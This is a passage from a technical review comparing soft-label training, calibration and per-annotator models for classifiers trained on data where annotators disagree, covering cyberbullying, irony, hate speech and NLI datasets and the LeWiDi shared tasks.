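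That last gain is small but probably real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.010, and retraining both models with five other seeds produced a gain each time, averaging 0.009. The researchers also hid one vote per comment from both training and calibration, and the soft-label model predicted the hidden votes better in all ten folds, by 0.009 in Brier score. But the calibrated hard-label model did slightly better on the 487 comments with a "severe" majority, so the gain comes from milder comments.

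The percentages are less reliable than the scores, because the noise floor is probably too low. It is calculated as (1 − Σ pₖ²)/5, using the observed vote shares in place of the annotator distribution. On average, five votes show less disagreement than the pool they come from, which makes the result a fifth too low. Correcting for this raises the floor from 0.069 to about 0.086. The researchers' simulation also gives 0.069, but it resamples the observed votes and so has the same bias. With the higher floor, the order stays the same, and the majority-fitted temperature, the vote-fitted map and the soft-label model with the map close about 54%, 72% and 76% of the gap, respectively.

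Calibration works well on this dataset because, once a model has roughly the right class and the right average spread of votes, little of the remaining variation seems predictable by any of the methods compared here. Giving every comment the average vote distribution for its predicted class requires only three distributions and scores 0.154, about the same as the uncalibrated soft-label model. Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model not trained on these comments, improves from 0.342 to 0.149 with the 12-parameter map. Replacing the map with a small network of about a thousand parameters lowers the hard-label model's score only from 0.144 to 0.143.

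The map also needs few votes. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.146 whether Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one vote per comment or to all five. They conclude that a platform could use the single labels it already has, but this is true only if each label is one annotator's vote. If the labels are majority verdicts, they are the wrong target for fitting the map.

Performance varies widely with how much the annotators agree. The models do best where annotators split three to two, with Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.07, and worst where all five agree, with scores of 0.32 to 0.34. A score of 0.33 on a unanimous comment corresponds to a probability of only about 0.59 for the right class, if the remaining probability goes to one other class. Unanimous comments make up 4% of the data, so a model can score well on average while being far too underconfident about them.

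Calibration did little to help identify the contested comments either. The soft-label model's rank correlation with annotator disagreement rose from 0.117 to 0.143, and its detection of contested comments stayed close to chance.

### Irony and abuse towards chatbots

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the experiment on EPIC, where annotators judged irony, and ConvAbuse, where they graded abuse on five levels. The figures are shares of each dataset's own gap:

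| Dataset | Temperature, fitted to majority labels | Map, fitted to votes | Soft-label training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement on all three datasets, and soft-label training adds a few points to the best calibration result. On EPIC, the soft-label model fitted both men's and women's votes slightly better than the calibrated hard-label model did. The paper's statement that temperature scaling closes most of the gap on every dataset is wrong for ConvAbuse, where it closes about a quarter of the gap and no method closes as much as a third.

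The vote-fitted map helped only on the cyberbullying data. On ConvAbuse it did worse than a single temperature, possibly because a full map for five classes has 30 parameters, which makes it easier to overfit and harder to optimize, particularly with the gradient-free search that the researchers describe for the cyberbullying map. This is an inference that the paper doesn't test. Before using the map, a developer should compare it with a single temperature on held-out votes.

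### Why Kohli found a smaller benefit

On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling lowered the KL divergence of Kohli's hard-label model only from 0.226 to 0.212, while training on soft labels reached 0.136. On the Brier score, the measure both studies used, temperature scaling achieved 13% of the improvement from soft-label training in Kohli's experiment and 81% in Bisharat and colleagues' cyberbullying study. The soft-label models in these Brier-score comparisons had not been calibrated.

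The best-supported explanation is that Kohli's hard-label model had little overconfidence to remove. Its voted-label ECE was already 0.036, and the fitted temperature was about 1.05, which barely changes the predictions. The models in the other two studies started out far too confident. Initial overconfidence also varied in earlier work. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. The best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39 on test data like the training data, but reached 3.61 on data from other sources. Kohli fine-tuned and tested on ChaosNLI, whereas Tao and colleagues applied models trained on ordinary MNLI data to items chosen for disagreement. The studies measured the difference in initial confidence directly, but it is an inference, though a strong one, that this difference explains most of the variation in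 how much calibration helped.

Checkpoint selection may explain why Kohli's model was so well calibrated to majority labels. Kohli kept the checkpoint with the lowest majority-label loss, and that checkpoint already has roughly the confidence that ordinary temperature scaling would produce. Bisharat and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, which left any overconfidence in place. This too is an inference, because neither study compared the two selection rules.

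Kohli also fitted the hard-label model's temperature only to majority labels, so the experiment doesn't show what vote-fitted calibration could achieve. Two other results suggest that it could achieve much more. The best model trained with label smoothing reached a KL divergence of 0.161 after its temperature was fitted to soft validation labels. That is 72% of the improvement from 0.226 to 0.136, without any soft labels from votes in training. By the Brier decomposition given earlier, a vote-fitted map would also achieve about 72% of the Brier-score gain if it reduced the hard-label model's reliability error to that of the soft-label model without changing its resolution. The second figure is calculated rather than tested, and the close agreement is partly luck.

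The number of votes explains less. Soft-label training helps even with small panels, since five votes per item gave Kohli 85% of the KL improvement available from 100, and noise in the test votes doesn't favour either kind of model. Panel size could still matter indirectly, because a five-vote majority label often differs from the pool's first choice, which keeps a temperature fitted to majority labels closer to one fitted to the votes. Ordinary temperature scaling may therefore work better on small panels, but no study has varied panel size in this comparison on text.

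The type of disagreement is a plausible but poorly tested explanation. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, trained soft-label models with a learned temperature for each item and compared them with ordinary soft-label models on five datasets:

| Dataset | Main source of disagreement | Accuracy, without and with item temperatures | Cross-entropy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
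| LabelMe photographs | Overlapping classes | 85.0% → 86.3% | 1.671 → 1.656 |
| Tweets, parts of speech | Ambiguous language | 80.0% → 80.0% | 1.268 → 1.547 |
| Phrase Detectives | Ambiguity and carelessness | 93.0% → 93.0% | 0.467 → 0.395 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Blurry images | 66.6% → 63.9% | 1.109 → 1.223 |
| ArMIS, Arabic tweets | Views on what is misogynistic | 77.8% → 76.8% | 0.586 → 0.636 |

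Uma and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how uncertain to be when the input shows that two labels fit, but not when the disagreement depends on who the annotators are. If so, soft-label training would suit NLI better than cyberbullying severity. However, the evidence is limited. The networks also differed between datasets. The temperatures were part of training, so the results don't directly concern post-hoc calibration.

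Finally, the size of the conflict depends on the measure. If Kohli's hard-label model had a calibration map fitted to the votes, much of the conflict could disappear on KL divergence and the Brier score, but it would probably remain on entropy correlation. Temperature scaling raised that correlation only from 0.487 to 0.491, while soft labels raised it to 0.643. Soft labels brought no such gain on the cyberbullying comments, where training on votes didn't help the model recognize disagreement. Calibration can replace soft-label training when the model can learn little about disagreement from the votes, but it is a much poorer substitute when the model can learn more.

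### Abstaining on contested texts

Recognizing contested items matters most when a classifier can decline to answer and pass a text to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the top probability is below a threshold. If the number of abstentions is fixed, calibration barely improves this rule because it hardly changes how the items rank by top probability.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) proposes using annotator disagreement to decide when a classifier should abstain. The system keeps an ordinary hard-label classifier, adds a second model that predicts how a crowd would vote, and abstains when the two distributions are far apart. The distance can be small even on a contested text if both models are equally divided, so the better versions add the classifier's entropy to the score.

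For NLI, the second model was a small network that learned from ChaosNLI vote shares. On 312 test items, the system could answer 76% at 80% accuracy, compared with 62% under a simple confidence threshold. At 90% accuracy, it could answer 36% instead of 8%. The classifier behind the simple threshold had trained only on ordinary SNLI and MNLI labels, so some of the gain may come from the system's training on more items like those in the test set.

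On hate speech, where each post had only one to five votes, the system did no better than the simple threshold. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which averages accuracy over all rates of abstention, was 0.929 for the system and 0.930 for the threshold. Temperature scaling left the threshold's result at 0.930, as expected with two classes. Using a soft-label model's confidence gave a smaller area, 0.918. At 95% accuracy, that model could classify only 32% of posts, compared with 48% for the hard-label model.

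The way Khurana and colleagues built their soft labels may partly explain the result. They applied a softmax to the votes for each class. If they used raw counts, a post with a single vote for "hateful" gets a target of 0.73, the same as a post with two votes for "hateful" and one against. The labels then don't distinguish disagreement from a shortage of annotators. This is an inference from the method, and using vote shares instead might have given a different result.

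Bisharat and colleagues tested whether even perfect knowledge of the votes would help. They sent between 10% and 50% of the cyberbullying comments to human moderators and measured the model's accuracy on the rest against the majority label. When they deferred 30% of comments, the results were:

- lowest model confidence first: 77.0%
- highest disagreement in the actual votes first: 75.0%
- both rankings combined: 77.2%

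The combined ranking was not significantly better than confidence alone. At 50%, it reached 82.8%, compared with 79.7% for confidence. Some of this gain doesn't come from catching more of the model's mistakes, because deferring the most contested comments removes those with the least reliable majority labels and makes the remaining test easier.

Although the model's confidence is only weakly related to annotator disagreement, it can help predict the model's errors. A platform that wants fewer wrong automatic decisions can therefore send low-confidence comments to moderators, but it can't rely on this method to find every divisive comment. Bisharat and colleagues recommend deferring by confidence and showing moderators the predicted vote shares, but they have not tested whether moderators make better decisions with that information.

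## Predicting individual annotators instead of one pooled distribution

A soft label doesn't record who cast each vote, so it can't show whether the same annotators take the same side across texts. To keep that information, researchers train models to predict each annotator's vote separately, then combine the predictions if they need a distribution.

### Two camps or four unsure people

Suppose four annotators, A to D, judge whether comments are abusive. In one team, A and B have a low threshold for abuse, and C and D have a high one. In another team, all four have the same threshold, and borderline comments leave each of them unsure. Here are three comments on which both teams split two to two:

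| Comment | Votes of A, B, C, D in the team with two camps | Votes of A, B, C, D in the unsure team | Soft label in both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, no, no | yes, no, yes, no | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | yes, yes, no, no | no, yes, yes, no | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | yes, yes, no, no | no, yes, no, yes | (0.5, 0.5) |

A classifier trained on these soft labels learns the same distribution from either team. A model of individuals would learn probabilities near 1 for A and B and near 0 for C and D in the first team, and about 0.5 for everyone in the second. Both sets average to 0.5, so individual predictions don't improve the forecast for a randomly chosen member. They help when a developer knows who will vote. In the first team, a panel of A and B would call every such comment abusive, and the full team would always split two to two. In the second team, four members voting independently would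 split that way only 37.5% of the time.

Real datasets contain such camps. In a dataset described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants called the tweet hateful and the control group did not. Each of those tweets has the soft label (0.5, 0.5).

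### One encoder with a head for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, set out the usual design. All annotators share a BERT encoder, and each has a separate classification head. The loss for a text adds up the cross-entropy over the annotators who labelled it:

L = −Σⱼ log qⱼ(yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is annotator j's vote, and qⱼ(yⱼ) is the probability that head j gives to it. Each head is updated only on texts its annotator labeled, but the encoder learns from every vote, so each head also benefits from texts its annotator did not label.

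Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues combined the heads by taking a majority vote over each head's top class. Averaging the heads' probabilities is better for forecasting a distribution. If four heads each give "abusive" a probability of 0.6, the average is 0.6, but the share of heads with "abusive" as their top class is 1.0. Averaging all the heads gives every annotator equal weight, whereas soft-label training gives more weight to people who labelled more texts. Averaging only the heads of the people who labelled a particular text forecasts that panel's votes instead of the whole pool's.

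In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts, averaging 4,807 labels each. A classifier with a separate head for each annotator had an F1 score of 59.5 against the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. The heads added less than two minutes to a 20-minute training run. Training a separate network for each annotator took about seven times as long and scored only 53.5, probably because each network was trained on only one person's labels.

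Disagreement between the heads also tracked annotator disagreement better than the majority-trained classifier's confidence did. But the majority-trained classifier had no information about disagreement, so this comparison doesn't show that annotator identities helped. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model with a single output to predict the amount of disagreement directly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual disagreement, about the same as with separate heads, so a pooled target worked about as well for finding contested posts.

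Separate heads need many labels per person. In a collection of Reddit posts labelled for emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had no positive examples of an emotion. Separate heads beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, separate heads did better on four, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

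### Three models of HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three BERT-base classifiers on HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged the heads' probabilities at test time. All three trained for three epochs. The results on about 1,900 test posts, with accuracy measured against the majority label, were:

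| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, divided posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, divided posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those split posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

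Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on the divided posts, and separate heads lowered it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that annotators should use a graded scale of harm instead.

The accuracy figures are weak support for that conclusion, because no model could do very well on this test. Suppose a share p of the annotator pool would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If three annotators split two to one, the probability that the majority chose "hateful" is

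p²(1 − p) / (p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²) = p

On posts with a 60–40 distribution, even a model that predicted the distribution exactly would match the majority label only 60% of the time, close to the 58% observed. Comparing the predicted distributions with the votes would test soft labels more fairly, and comparing each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels would do the same for separate heads, but the paper reports neither comparison.

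The lower confidence of the separate heads is also hard to interpret. Muhumuza and colleagues call it better calibration, but they measured it only on errors, and a model that was less confident about everything would get the same result. The heads also had little training data. The 15,383 training posts have three votes each, so the 106 heads averaged at most 435 votes each, less than a tenth of the Gab figure. Averaging many poorly trained heads could lower confidence even if none had learned its annotator's views.

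The study's better evidence about why people disagreed comes from the words HateXplain's annotators highlighted to explain their labels. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who chose the same label (an average of 0.586 versus 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that many annotators noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful, although any single dissenting vote could still be a mistake.

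### The 2023 shared task

An early result in favour of individual models came from the 2023 Learning with Disagreements competition. In *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Shahriar and Solorio (2023) trained one BERT model per annotator and averaged the outputs. This gave lower cross-entropy than a BERT model trained directly on soft labels, with 0.169 against 0.309 on the Brexit tweets and 0.268 against 0.575 on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that three people labelled for misogyny. F1 was slightly lower on both datasets.

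The size of this gain is doubtful. The six annotators disagreed on 31% of the Brexit tweets, and even a five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.45. If the test tweets were typical, no model could have a cross-entropy below about 0.14, yet a version of the averaged model with extra annotator information scored 0.083. Shahriar and Solorio's published formula has only one term per tweet, so their calculation may have left out one of the two classes.

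The best official scores were 0.235 on the Brexit tweets and 0.469 on ArMIS. The top two teams overall trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst-performing teams. A team that used a separate head for each annotator came 20th of 30. In their 2023 overview, Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the implementation mattered as well as the method.

### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 competition separately scored how well systems predicted the distribution of annotators' votes (the soft-label task) and individual annotators' labels (the perspectivist task). Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference.

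For irony and NLI, the soft-label score was based on Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on numerical scales, it was Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability is misplaced and how many points along the scale it would have to move. The perspectivist score for irony and NLI was the error rate. For sarcasm and paraphrases, it was the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

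Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks with the language model Gemma-3-12B. They fine-tuned it to predict a person's next rating from a prompt containing that person's earlier ratings. For the soft-label task, they averaged the predictions for everyone who rated the item, and on two datasets they also mixed in each person's single most suitable answer. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by prompting GPT-4o with ten of each annotator's earlier ratings, without fine-tuning. The team twinhter came third with a BERT-based model fine-tuned on pairs of texts and annotators.

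| Task | System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label | Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| Soft-label | GPT-4o, prompted | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| Soft-label | BERT with annotator information | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Soft-label | Most frequent answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Perspectivist | Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
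| Perspectivist | GPT-4o, prompted | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| Perspectivist | BERT with annotator information | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Perspectivist | Most frequent answer | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Lower is better throughout. The paraphrase and NLI test sets had only 50 items each, so their scores are less reliable.

Ignatev and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on soft labels without annotator information. On sarcasm, its best score was 0.797, close to GPT-4o's 0.792. On paraphrases it did much worse, scoring 1.558 against GPT-4o's 1.120. The paraphrase dataset had only 400 training items, with four votes each on an 11-point scale, so every item had at least seven points with no votes. GPT-4o's prompts also included the annotators' written explanations. Model size is probably not the main reason for the gap, because twinhter's fine-tuned BERT model, which used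 annotator information and explanations, scored 0.983.

Earlier ratings were the most useful information about annotators. When Sorensen and Choi gave their model one earlier rating per annotator instead of as many as would fit in the prompt, its soft-label score worsened from 0.746 to 0.851 on sarcasm and from 1.20 to 2.27 on paraphrases. Removing age, gender and other demographic details barely changed the scores.

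The competition gave annotator-aware systems an advantage they might not have in practice. Teams knew who had rated each test item, and Leonardelli and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that all these annotators also appeared in the training data. In the two-camp example, a panel of A, B and C would vote two to one for "abusive". A model given the panel's identities could predict 0.67, while a soft-label model would predict 0.5. The results support individual predictions for a known panel, but they don't show whether such predictions help forecast the votes of new people.

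### Men's and women's votes on irony

Bisharat and colleagues used EPIC, the irony dataset, to test how well one shared model fits two groups. They scored its predictions separately against men's and women's votes. The Brier scores were:

| Model | Men's votes | Women's votes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| Majority labels, then calibration to the votes | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
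| Soft labels | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Compared with the calibrated majority-label model, soft-label training improved the score by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. Both gains were statistically significant, but the change in the gap between them was not. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to the shared model, which can predict only one distribution per text.

That limit exists, but sampling noise could also produce a gap. On an item with a 70–30 distribution, a perfect model has an expected Brier score of 0.14 against three votes and 0.21 against two. If fewer women than men voted on many items, the women's score would be worse even if the model represented both groups equally well. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in vote counts may explain part of the gap.

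Small panels also complicate their finding that men's and women's majorities differ on 26% of items. If three men and three women all voted according to the same 70–30 distribution, their majorities would differ 34% of the time.

When groups of annotators really differ, the makeup of the pool determines which group a soft label fits best. Suppose 30% of men and 70% of women find a reply ironic. With equal numbers of men and women, the expected soft label for "ironic" is 0.5, and its squared error, summed over both classes, is 0.08 for each group. With three men for every woman, the expected soft label is 0.4, and the error is 0.02 for men and 0.18 for women.

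### What individual models require

A per-annotator model needs a record of who gave each label, which many datasets don't publish. Publishing it raises privacy concerns, because the model learns individuals' views on sensitive subjects. Even when annotators are identified, most crowdworkers label too few texts to train a head. For pools with thousands of annotators, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping people who label alike and training one head per group. This needs fewer heads but, like pooling, hides differences within each group.

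Developers must also decide how to weight the annotators' predictions. A platform could average the predictions from all the heads, give each demographic group equal weight, or give more weight to the people whom a comment targets. These choices can produce different decisions about the same comment. If developers choose weights only to match the majority label, they may exclude the dissenting views that the method was supposed to preserve. A soft label avoids an explicit choice, but the weights then depend on which annotators were recruited.

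### When a pooled soft label is enough

In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches on a task where disagreement comes mostly from difficult texts. Annotators decided how two sentences relate when no word such as "because" states the relation. Each item had ten votes, and all the models used RoBERTa-base. Besides separate heads, they tested annotator embeddings, which add a list of numbers learned for each annotator to the text's representation.

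| Model | Cross-entropy, 5 classes | Cross-entropy, 17 classes | Accuracy on individual votes, 5 classes | Accuracy on individual votes, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.708 | 3.071 | 44% | 28% |
| Soft labels | 1.341 | 2.265 | 46% | 29% |
| Annotator embeddings | 1.402 | 2.947 | 84% | 44% |
| Separate heads | not reported | not reported | 34% | 10% |

With 17 classes, soft labels were clearly best at predicting the distribution. With five classes, soft labels had the lower cross-entropy, but embeddings had the lower Manhattan distance (0.367 against 0.547). Embeddings were much better at predicting individual votes in both cases. Separate heads matched the majority label on only 3% of items with 17 classes, which is worse than random guessing, so their training may have failed.

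A pooled soft label is enough for forecasting how the whole annotator pool, or new people drawn from it, would vote, and it is safer when each annotator has labelled only a few texts. Modelling annotators individually is worth testing when a small, stable panel has labelled many texts, or when a decision depends on a particular group's view.

A team that has annotator identities can test whether they improve predictions before committing to an individual model. It can train one model on soft labels and another that also receives the annotator's identity, then compare their log scores on held-out individual votes. If identity doesn't improve the score, the individual model has learned no stable differences between annotators that a soft label would hide.
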